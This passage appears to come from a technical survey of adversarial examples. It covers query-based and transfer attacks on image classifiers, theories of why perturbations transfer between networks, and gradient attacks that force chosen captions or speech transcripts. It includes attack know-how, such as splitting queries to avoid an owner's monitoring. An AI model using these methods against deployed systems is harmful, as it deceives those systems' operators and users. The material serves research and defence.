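Query-based attacks need no surrogate. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the target's probabilities. If brightening part of an image lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.88, brightening it further may lower it more, and the attacker can estimate the gradient from many such tests. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the top label, which most small changes don't affect. Attackers commonly start with an image that the target already mislabels and gradually make it more like the original, undoing any step that makes the label correct.

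These attacks can take many queries. Estimating the gradient once by testing each value in a 224 × 224 colour image separately would take over 150,000. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many values at once, but they have to start again for every new image. By contrast, Papernot and colleagues trained a surrogate with 800 queries and then used it to build 10,000 adversarial examples. Liu and colleagues used public networks and needed no queries before submitting their images to Clarifai.

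Training a surrogate may take many more queries for realistic images than for digits. Dong and colleagues say that it takes a tremendous number on data like ImageNet. This is plausible, because Papernot and colleagues found that larger inputs and more complex targets increased the number of queries, and they started their traffic-sign surrogates from 500 or 1,000 images instead of 100. Training does not require the target's full confidence scores, although Dong and colleagues say it does. Papernot and colleagues used only labels and discarded the probabilities that Amazon returned.

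Heavy querying may also expose the attacker. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* that it inevitably alerts the model's owner. Papernot and colleagues are less sure, because several users could split the queries. Whether the owner notices depends on how closely the service monitors its users. An attack that relies on transfer alone gives the owner much less to notice, because the first image the attacker submits may already be the adversarial example.

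An attacker who can query the target model sees whether each attempt has worked and can continue until one does. Queries also let the attacker follow the target's own decision boundary, so the attack does not depend on a public network resembling the target. An attacker who relies on transfer has neither advantage, which is a serious handicap when the attack must produce a particular label.

Zhang and colleagues tried to attack models without querying them or knowing their task. They trained a generator, a network that turns an image into a perturbed version, to disrupt the features that an ImageNet classifier computes in its middle layers. These features are less tied to particular labels than the classifier's final output, so networks trained for other tasks may compute similar ones. Although the generator had trained only on ImageNet, it could alter pictures of birds, cars or aircraft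 to attack classifiers that distinguish bird species or car and aircraft models. With changes limited to 10 brightness steps, its average advantage over earlier attacks was up to 25.91% on these specialised tasks and up to 7.71% on broader ones such as CIFAR-10.

### Comparing transfer attacks fairly

Published transfer rates are hard to compare even when two papers run nearly the same test. Dong and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both built examples on Inception v3 and counted how many fooled Inception v4:

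| Attack | Dong and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| Many steps | 22.8% | 14.8% |
| Many steps with momentum | 48.8% | 36.6% |

Xie and colleagues allowed slightly smaller perturbations and used different photographs. They also took nearly twice as many steps, which makes the plain attack transfer less well. Comparing the momentum result from one paper with the plain result from the other could therefore show an improvement of 34 points or only 14, depending on which paper supplied which result.

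The choice of baseline matters within a single paper too. The plain many-step attack is easy to beat because it transfers worse than the older single-step method, which also needs less computation. Random resizing reaches a success rate of 35.5% on Inception v4, compared with 14.8% for the plain many-step attack and 23.5% for the single-step method. On the three networks with adversarial training, resizing alone did worse than the single-step method, fooling them 2.8% to 5.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% to 8.0%.

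In 2017, the machine-learning conference NIPS held a competition for attacks and defences, and Dong and colleagues won both attack categories using momentum and ensembles. Xie and colleagues later added resizing to momentum and tested the combined attack on three leading defences from the competition and three of the organisers' baseline models. They reported an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for momentum without resizing. But all three baselines were also in the ensemble used to build the examples, so the results on them measure white-box success. On the three defences alone, the attack averaged 51.4% with resizing and 35.7% without it. Resizing therefore helped more against the defences than the overall averages suggest, although the attack succeeded much less often.

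Even this smaller comparison is biased towards the new attack, because the attack was in effect optimised against one of the three defences, which randomly resized and padded its inputs. Success against that defence rose from 45.7% to 69.8%. Against the competition's winning defence, which used a network to remove noise from images, the combined attack succeeded only 20.0% of the time, up from 14.9%.

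*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random transformations can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust, meaning that it resists small perturbations itself. Random resizing causes most of the reduction. Research on transfer has usually treated random transformations as beneficial however the surrogate was trained. Most of the older results come from ordinary surrogates, so a ranking of attacks based on them may not hold for robust ones.

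## Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, so they cannot come only from accidents in the first network's training. The models must have something in common, and researchers have looked for it in their weights, the position of their decision boundaries, and patterns in the training data.

### Similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer with the same linear argument they used to explain adversarial examples. If a model's loss behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values, a perturbation can fool the model without matching the weights exactly, as long as it is large enough and points broadly in a direction that raises the loss. A perturbation built on one model should therefore fool any other model with similar weights.

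They also suggested that separately trained networks have similar weights because networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier learns nearly the same weights whichever part of the data it is trained on, because learning algorithms pick up patterns that hold across the whole dataset.

If this is right, different models should often misclassify the same examples and give them the same wrong label. To test this, the researchers built adversarial digits on a maxout network and gave them to an essentially linear softmax classifier and a nonlinear radial basis function (RBF) network. Of the digits that the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of that gap arises because the RBF network made fewer mistakes on these digits. Among the digits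 that each classifier also got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%.

Two models guessing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. Even models that worked in unrelated ways would agree more often than that, because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0. This may partly explain the RBF network's 54.3% agreement. Because the RBF network also agreed with the softmax classifier 53.6% of the time, Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that it too has a strong linear component. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations, and Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, not that it explains every shared mistake.

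Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), with a perturbation they computed without any model. They averaged the MNIST 3s and 7s separately, then moved each digit towards the other class along the line between the two averages. The perturbations had an L2 norm of 4, or about 36 brightness steps per pixel. The digits remained easy to read, though some contained a faint trace of the other digit.

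| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

In these tests, every linear or quadratic classifier that ignored the direction between the class averages had low accuracy. An accurate one must use that direction, which makes it vulnerable to shifts along it. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that this weakness carries over to models that first compute features from the pixels, under one condition. Moving an image along the line between the class averages must move its features mostly along the line between the average features of each class. The quadratic model and the deep network met this condition, but the convolutional network, which was the hardest to fool, did not.

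The same approach worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for malware detection. Changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no properties, on average, reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a deep network. So different models can be vulnerable to changes in the same direction, which comes from the data, although perturbations of this size are far from invisible.

### Gradients that barely align

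Liu and colleagues found evidence against the linear explanation on ImageNet. They computed the gradients of their five networks on the same photographs. For each pair of networks, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average for each pair was between 0.01 and 0.04. Even the three ResNets, which have similar designs, had almost perpendicular gradients.

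These values are small but larger than chance would produce, so the networks' gradients have a little in common. Two random directions in a space with 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, and it is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average over 100 photographs should be even closer to zero.

How much should such a weak alignment help an attacker? Suppose the attacker moves an image a distance B along the surrogate's gradient. If the target's gradient is g and the angle between the two gradients is θ, the target's loss rises by approximately

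B‖g‖cos θ.

With cos θ = 0.02, the attacker gets one-fiftieth of the effect of a direct attack, so the attacker would need a perturbation about 50 times as large. Real attacks need smaller perturbations than this. Changes of 1 to 2 brightness steps were enough to fool the surrogates, and changes averaging about 23 brightness steps, made in a single move along the surrogate's gradient, fooled the other networks 75% to 93% of the time. Random noise explains some of these errors, but far from all.

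This is likely because a gradient describes only the slope at one point, while the attack succeeds or fails at the decision boundary, some distance away. Liu and colleagues drew the boundaries for a photograph of an anemone fish by taking a flat slice through the space of images and recording the label each network gave at each point. One axis of the slice was VGG-16's gradient, and the other was a random perpendicular direction.

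The five networks' boundaries were closely aligned. Each network labelled the fish correctly only in an area around the original photograph, and this area was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. As the image moved along the gradient, all three ResNets first mislabelled it as "orange", but their labels differed further out.

Moving in the opposite direction along the gradient also reached the decision boundary much sooner than moving in a random direction, even though it should have made the correct label more secure. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the gradient changing direction over larger distances, which makes a linear approximation unreliable there.

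The slice also helps explain two results from earlier sections. VGG-16's correct region contained a small hole that the other networks' regions did not have. A tiny perturbation that lands in such a hole fools VGG-16 but does not transfer. Each network also assigned only 9 to 21 of its thousand labels in the slice, so an attack that moves in a single direction will rarely produce the label the attacker wants.

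In another slice, Liu and colleagues used a targeted perturbation built on every network except ResNet-101. The regions where those four networks gave the chosen label nearly coincided. ResNet-101's region had almost the same centre but was much smaller. An attack built on several networks can therefore succeed against another by landing near the middle of a region they share. These pictures cover one photograph and two dimensions at a time, so they illustrate the explanation but provide only limited evidence for it.

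### Nearby boundaries and shared subspaces

Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between models' decision boundaries across the whole MNIST test set. They started from each digit and moved towards an adversarial example, the nearest digit of another class, or a random point that the model put in another class. They recorded how far they had to go in each direction before each model changed its answer.

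For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the starting digit in all three directions, including the random one. For example, in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, the boundary of a logistic regression model was about 4 away from the starting digit, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. These models therefore divide up the space of digits in much the same way, and not only along a few weak directions.

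For two deep networks, the average gap between their decision boundaries in the adversarial direction was 0.32. Crossing the surrogate's boundary typically took a perturbation of 1.64, so a perturbation about 20% larger would, on average, cross the target's boundary too. This fits the 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, in which making the perturbations about two-thirds larger turned weak transfer into strong transfer. When the target had undergone adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, which is still small compared with the perturbation of norm 5 used in the attack. The gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, possibly because of how the version used handled ten classes.

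The paper also estimates how many independent directions lead to an adversarial example. Suppose an attack straight along the gradient needs a perturbation of length d, and the budget is ε. If the loss is linear, a direction works when enough of it points along the gradient, and the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that work is

k = (ε/d)², rounded down,

up to the number of pixel values. If the budget is five times d, for instance, there are 25 such directions. Each has one-fifth of its length along the gradient, which is just enough.

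With perturbations limited to an L2 norm of 5, the researchers found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a fully connected surrogate network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper target network. Random combinations of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of about 15 directions fooled the surrogate, and only about 2 of those transferred to the target.

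Tramèr and colleagues argue that two models' sets of adversarial examples are more likely to overlap when each set occupies more dimensions. But the number of dimensions, k, depends on the perturbation budget ε as much as on the networks, and doubling ε multiplies k by four. A budget of 5 is large for MNIST, since a real 4 and a real 9 were only 2.83 apart in Goodfellow's comparison, described earlier. The figure of 25 dimensions therefore doesn't apply to perturbations too small to see.

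Finding a direction that fools the surrogate also doesn't guarantee transfer. Another method in the paper searched only the region around each digit where the surrogate is exactly linear. It fooled the surrogate on 93% of digits, but only 17% of its examples transferred, compared with 95% for the ordinary gradient attack. For 70% of digits, none of the perturbations it found fooled the target.

There is less evidence from colour images. *PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against transfer attacks, reports a test of 264 adversarial versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, built on different surrogate models. If the perturbations lay in a shared subspace, a few directions should account for most of the variation among them. The results, shown for three images, gave some support to the idea of a shared subspace when the surrogates had been trained to be robust.

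### A task where transfer fails

Nearby boundaries explain why an example transfers, but not why separately trained models have nearby boundaries. Two models can both be accurate but vulnerable without sharing their weaknesses, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by constructing a task in which this happens.

In one experiment, researchers began with a linear and a quadratic model that told 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy. More than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every digit so that the pixels' signs were opposite in 3s and the same in 7s.

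The product of the two pixels was now negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it learned to use this product. A linear model can only compute a weighted sum, and no weighted sum separates the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it kept using the shape of the digit instead.

Both models remained easy to fool, but with different perturbations. Changing the signs of the centre pixels fooled the quadratic model and had no effect on the linear one, while ordinary adversarial examples for the linear model did not fool the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. Transfer therefore requires models to rely on some of the same patterns, as models trained on an ordinary dataset usually do.

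### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same real patterns in the data. On this view, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that improves its accuracy. An attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a small perturbation, which fools every network that relies on it.

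Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ allowed by the budget:

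E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose a faint checkerboard pattern makes certain pixels 2 brightness steps lighter than average in one class of images and 2 steps darker in the other. Dividing the shift by 2 gives a feature that always equals the label, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can change this feature by 4, which reduces its usefulness to −3. If the pixels were instead 50 steps lighter or darker, and the shift were divided by 50, the same attack would reduce the usefulness only from 1 to 0.84.

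Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simpler problem, in which the points in each class follow a normal distribution. For example, one measurement might average 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1, while another averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best classifier weights each measurement by its average in the first class divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 250. The second measurement deserves its large weight because its values almost never overlap between the classes, but an attacker can change the classification by shifting it by just over 0.1. Any model that learns the problem well from a separate sample will have similar weights, so the same shift will fool it too.

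### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose a different label t, perturbed the image until an ordinary network classified it as t, and recorded t as the correct label. On CIFAR-10 the L2 budget was 0.5, an average of about 2 brightness steps per pixel value, so a person would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "truck".

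They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with their true labels. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the original network, the new network would have learned nothing that helped with clean images. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
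| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class given the next label in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence. Every dog in that training set has the same wrong label, so a network that learned to recognise dogs by their visible shape would give that wrong label to every clean dog. To classify clean images correctly, the trained network had to learn from the perturbations.

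Another experiment tested whether changing the data alone could make a network robust. For each training image, the researchers generated a new image that produced nearly the same activations in an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer. They started from an unrelated photograph so that any features the robust network ignored would have no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on the generated images, without adversarial examples.

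| How the CIFAR-10 network was trained | Clean images | Attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt from a robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

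Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network produced a partly robust network, though a much less robust one than adversarial training did. Networks with other designs gave the same result, so the images did not simply encode the original network's weights. Vulnerability therefore depends at least partly on the training data.

Ilyas and colleagues linked this to transfer by training five network designs on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations built on a ResNet-50. When a design reached higher accuracy on clean images after this training, normally trained networks of the same design were also more easily fooled by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This is the expected result if transfer occurs when two networks learn the same non-robust features. But the test covered only five designs, and a design similar to ResNet-50 might score high on both measures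 for other reasons.

The experiments also count against Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes adversarial examples, because patterns that a network learns by overfitting would not help another network classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the directions in the shared subspaces that Tramèr and colleagues measured correspond to non-robust features that the models use in similar ways. They also think local linearity is an incomplete explanation, because some adversarial examples lie where the network isn't locally linear, and less linear networks are not more robust.

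### Adversarial examples that don't transfer

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper in August 2019. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) argued that useful features are only part of the explanation. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network and almost no others.

An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, which may add real features of that class. If the attacker wants a dog to look like a plane to the network, for example, the gradient may make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran tried to remove this part of the perturbation. He trained ten more networks and minimised

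loss(f, x′, t) + average loss(fᵢ, x′, y),

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the chosen label and y is the true one. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one.

He then tested the examples on a newly trained network, and repeated the experiment with mislabelled images. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Both attacks fooled the network they were built on at least 98.6% of the time.

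| Attack | New network gives the chosen label | After retraining, accuracy on true labels | After retraining, accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ budget | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ budget | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, L2 budget | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

"Shifted labels" are the wrong labels that a network would learn from the visible content of the mislabelled images. The network retrained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned mainly from that content. Although the perturbations had fooled the original network, they taught the retrained one nothing useful about the real classes.

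Ilyas's group answered all the replies in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not by itself make it robust. They also noted that when Nakkiran's examples stopped transferring between networks, they also stopped working as training data. When the group added his attack to their plot of the five network designs, it fell on the same trend line.

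Nakkiran's result shows that adversarial examples can exist without shared features, but that they then don't transfer. The table weakens one claim in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", that networks trained on the paper's mislabelled images rely more on the perturbations than on the visible content. In Nakkiran's replication with the standard attack, this was true for the L2 budget (33.2% against 27.3%) but not for the L∞ budget (23.7% against 40.4%). How strongly a network prefers non-robust features therefore depends on how the researchers built the perturbations.

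Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no weak direction. Every image is nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could resist L∞ changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 could then flip its prediction on almost any test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This supports Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, and Engstrom and colleagues accept that it demonstrates this.

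### Other objections to the features account

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the experiment with random target labels because a perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible feature, and a new network could learn from that rather than from invisible ones. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels have no correlation with this feature, but if an attacker can move it by 0.1 towards each assigned label, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.1, which may be enough to learn from.

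Goh measured this leakage using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained only on those features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when the training labels were random. It reached only 6.81% when each class had the next class's label, below the 10% expected from guessing. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result, and the lower figure of 43.7% from the next-label training set is better evidence for non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they designed that training set partly to rule out leakage.

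In a separate reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition, even though its fragile part doesn't predict the label. Ilyas et al. accept this but reply that such mixtures could not have produced their experimental result, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label. A network trained on those images would then fail on clean ones.

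Goh also looked for non-robust features in a linear classifier that separates trucks from frogs. No single component of the images was both fragile and very useful, but combining many weak, fragile components produced a feature that was both. This is similar to Goodfellow's argument that many small changes add up, except that it concerns the features the classifier learns from rather than the attacker's changes to the input.

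Nakkiran goes further and considers the definition vacuous, because it counts any function of the image as a feature, and by that standard every dataset has non-robust features. Nobody in this exchange offered a definition that avoids both problems, so the evidence for non-robust features depends on the experiments.

Wallace suggested that the new network in these experiments might simply be copying the old one through its mistakes, a process known as distillation. He showed that networks can also learn from images that another model has mislabelled without any attack. Engstrom and colleagues consider this the same phenomenon. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a field "frog", a new network trained on that label can learn the same association, which will help it recognise real frogs. Copying helps only if the copied patterns predict real labels. This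 is a good answer to the claim that the perturbations contain nothing useful, though it leaves open to what extent most networks would find the useful patterns in a perturbation on their own.

Hendrycks and Gilmer trained models on only the finest detail in images, which looks meaningless to people, and the models still learned to classify. They see adversarial examples as one case of a general problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that stop working when conditions change. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should cover more than small perturbations.

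### Why some surrogates work better than others

Examples built on one model may transfer well to another even when examples built on the second transfer poorly to the first. Shared features do not explain this asymmetry. In the approximation used above for ImageNet gradients, B‖g‖cos θ, the angle between the two gradients is the same in both directions. When perturbations are equally large, this leaves two possible sources of asymmetry, the size of the target's gradient g and how far the target's loss has to rise before the label changes.

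Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network normally and another on adversarial examples, then attacked each with examples built on the other. Examples built on the normal network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples built on the adversarially trained network fooled the normal one 40.9% of the time. The network that was easier to attack directly was also easier to fool by transfer. The strongly regularised linear classifier in the 2013 experiment fits the same pattern. Regularisation keeps a model's weights, and therefore its gradients, small, and examples from the other models hardly affected this classifier.

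Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because the attacker rescales the perturbation to fit the budget. Nakkiran describes the gradient as having one component along real features and another that is random, and a calculation helps explain why attacks on several networks transfer better. Suppose every network's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of a part that all networks share and a private part unrelated to any other network's. A cosine of 0.04 between two networks, the highest that Liu and colleagues measured, means the shared part has length 0.2. Averaging the gradients of four networks leaves the shared part unchanged but halves the length of the private part. The cosine between this average and the gradient of a fifth network is then about 0.076, nearly twice as high.

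Private components may also explain why logistic regression was a better surrogate than a deep network in the MNIST experiments by Papernot and colleagues. A simple model has less capacity to learn quirks of its own, so more of its gradient should point in directions that other models share.

A surrogate with a little adversarial training should probably produce more transferable examples. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a classifier that separates two clouds of points, and showed that robust training can turn its gradient towards the line between the class averages. Tramèr and colleagues found that moving images of digits along the line between their class averages fooled several kinds of model. Too much robustness could make the examples transfer less well, because a surrogate that ignores all fragile features gives the attacker no information about the ones an ordinary target uses.

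### Features packed into shared dimensions

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied this in toy models in 2022. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one image, but an attacker can activate many features at once.

Suppose a network detects dogs along a direction that overlaps by 0.1 with the direction of each of 50 rarely used features. Activating all 50 at a strength of 0.2 raises the dog signal by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as a clear sign of a dog would, without adding anything dog-like to the image. This resembles the linear argument, but the small changes add up across features inside the network instead of across pixels.

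On this account, adversarial examples are bugs caused by limited space, and they could persist in larger networks if those networks also represent more features. The account explains transfer only if different networks pack their features in similar ways, perhaps because the data determine which features rarely occur together and can safely overlap. If each network's arrangement were arbitrary, its adversarial examples, like Nakkiran's, would not fool other networks.

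Superposition also does not easily explain the results from the mislabelled training sets. If the perturbations worked only by interference between unrelated features, a network trained on them should not have learned to recognise real cats and dogs. Superposition cannot be the only cause of adversarial examples, because linear classifiers have them too, and they have no hidden layer in which to pack features.

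### What each account explains

The explanations are partly compatible. For example, non-robust features could be why models have similar weights and nearby boundaries. The table compares each explanation with the results in this section and the earlier ones.

| Account | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Why simple models make good surrogates, and why shifting digits towards another class average fools several kinds of model | How examples transfer between ImageNet networks whose gradients are almost perpendicular |
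| Nearby boundaries | Why the smallest perturbations transfer badly and slightly larger ones transfer well | Why separately trained models have nearby boundaries |
| Non-robust features | Why networks trained on separate images share weaknesses, and why a network can learn real classes from perturbations | Adversarial examples that fool only one network, or that result from memorised label errors |
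| Superposition | How a network can be vulnerable where the data contain no useful fragile pattern | Why the perturbations transfer, and why other networks can learn real classes from them |

Targeted attacks are the hardest case for the features account. If a perturbation adds real features of the chosen class, another network that uses those features should give the chosen label. In Nakkiran's tests of a standard attack, the second network gave the chosen label 52% to 83% of the time, but the two networks had the same design and training images, and there were only ten labels. When Liu and colleagues tested ImageNet networks, targeted examples made with a single surrogate hardly ever got the chosen label from another network.

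Those networks also usually gave different wrong labels when the attack had no target label, though the ResNets agreed with one another more often than with VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. Some of the agreement may come from how the perturbation looks, since in a related test "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for four of the five networks.

The features that ImageNet networks share therefore seem to be enough to move an image out of its true class, but seldom enough to move it into a particular other class. Building the perturbation on four networks at once was much better at moving images into a chosen class, which suggests that the networks also share features of that class and that an attack on a single network mostly misses them.

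## From labels to text: perturbed inputs that change generated output

The models attacked in the earlier sections return one label from a fixed list. Captioning systems, speech recognisers and chat models generate text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word, part of a word or a single character. Attacks on these systems still use gradients but need a different loss function and a different test of success.

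### A loss for sentences

Given an image x, a model assigns a sentence y of L tokens the probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_L | y₁, …, y_L₋₁, x),

because each token depends on the image and on the tokens before it. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the loss for the sentence is the total of the losses for its tokens. A targeted attacker lowers this total for a sentence they have chosen. An untargeted attacker raises it for a correct sentence.

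To compute the loss for a token, the attacker gives the model the earlier tokens of the target sentence, whether or not the model would have written them. This is called teacher forcing, and it lets the attacker compute every term in the sum with one pass through the model.

Suppose a target has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.01 and 0.9. Their losses are about 0.11, 0.22, 4.61 and 0.11, so nearly all of the total comes from the third token, and following the gradient mostly raises that token's probability. If the model always writes the most likely token, it will produce the whole target once each target token is the most likely one in its position, even if the loss is still above zero. But if it writes a different third token, the fourth may change too.

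Success is also harder to judge when an attack targets text. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but two good captions of one photograph can share few words, and an output can be wrong in ways that don't matter. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that making a speech recogniser write "sentense" for "sentence" does an attacker little good. Researchers therefore choose a criterion for success, such as an exact match with the target, the target appearing somewhere in the output, the presence of certain keywords, or similarity to a reference text. The choice can change the success rate a great deal.

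### Captions

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the captioning system Show-and-Tell. In this system, an Inception v3 network turns the image into a vector, and a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, writes a caption from that vector.

They adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers by summing its logit loss over the words of the target caption. Once a target word's logit exceeds every other word's by a set margin, that word stops affecting the search, so the search can concentrate on the remaining words. Each target was a caption the system had written for another photograph, which guaranteed that the system could produce it.

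The system wrote the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 photographs. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 2.2, on a pixel scale of −1 to 1. At Inception v3's usual input size of 299 × 299 pixels, that is about half a brightness step per value, so saving the image as an ordinary file might undo part of the perturbation.

In another version, the caption only had to contain one, two or three chosen keywords, in any order. This succeeded 96% to 97.5% of the time. Keywords can conflict when, for example, "dog" and "cat" both become likely as the second word of the caption, where only one can appear. The researchers changed the loss so that a position already filled by one keyword no longer counted towards the others. Three keywords still required a slightly larger perturbation than a full caption, perhaps because the search also had to find a sentence containing them.

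Attacking the image network alone was much less effective. Chen and colleagues used two standard attacks that made the Inception v3 classifier return a chosen label every time. Show-and-Tell's captions for the same images mentioned the label, or a broader term such as "food" for "broccoli", only 34.5% of the time for one attack and 22.4% for the other. Training on captions had also changed Show-and-Tell's copy of Inception v3, which may explain part of the drop. Even without that change, a label depends on only some of the information in the image network's output, and the caption generator can use the rest.

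The perturbations also transferred to Show-Attend-and-Tell, a related system, but only when they were larger. BLEU-1 scores how many words two captions share, from 0 to 1. By this measure, the two systems' captions for clean images scored 0.649 against each other. With perturbations of average norm 3.3, the second system's captions were still closer to its original ones (0.474) than to the targets (0.395). At a norm of 21.8, about ten times the average in the main experiment, they were closer to the targets (0.534 against 0.339).

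Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining gap reflects ordinary disagreement between the systems. That is fair for single words, but a good part of the longer wording was lost. For matching runs of up to four words, the output scored 0.245 against the targets, while the two systems scored 0.352 against each other on clean images. Both systems had also learned from the same photographs and used the same type of image network, which should help transfer.

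Chen and colleagues describe their attack as the first on image captioning. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), released a few months earlier, had already made a system write captions chosen by the attacker for parts of an image. In one example, the system still drew boxes around the plates in a photograph but described each one as a window on a building.

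### Speech

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a network that turns recorded speech into text. It divides the sound into 50 frames a second and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To get the text, it merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so "a a b _ _ b", where the underscore is a blank, becomes "abb". Many sequences of symbols reduce to the same phrase, and the loss for a phrase is the negative logarithm of their total probability.

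Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and gave each one ten wrong phrases as targets. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the target phrase exactly, and every attack succeeded. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about 1/35 as high. They compare this to the difference between someone talking and the background noise in a quiet room. Some perturbations were much louder, with peaks only 15 decibels below the recording's.

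Longer target transcriptions required louder perturbations, by about 0.1 decibels per extra character. Perturbations averaging 20 decibels below the original music could also make the system transcribe it as speech. Silence was the easiest target, and perturbations more than 45 decibels below the recording were enough to make the system write nothing.

The fast gradient sign method could make DeepSpeech transcribe a phrase incorrectly, but it could not make the model output a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner see this as evidence that Goodfellow's linear explanation fails for audio. But in their earlier tests on images, the method also caused errors easily and rarely produced a chosen label. So its failure on audio may have more to do with targeting a specific output than with sound.

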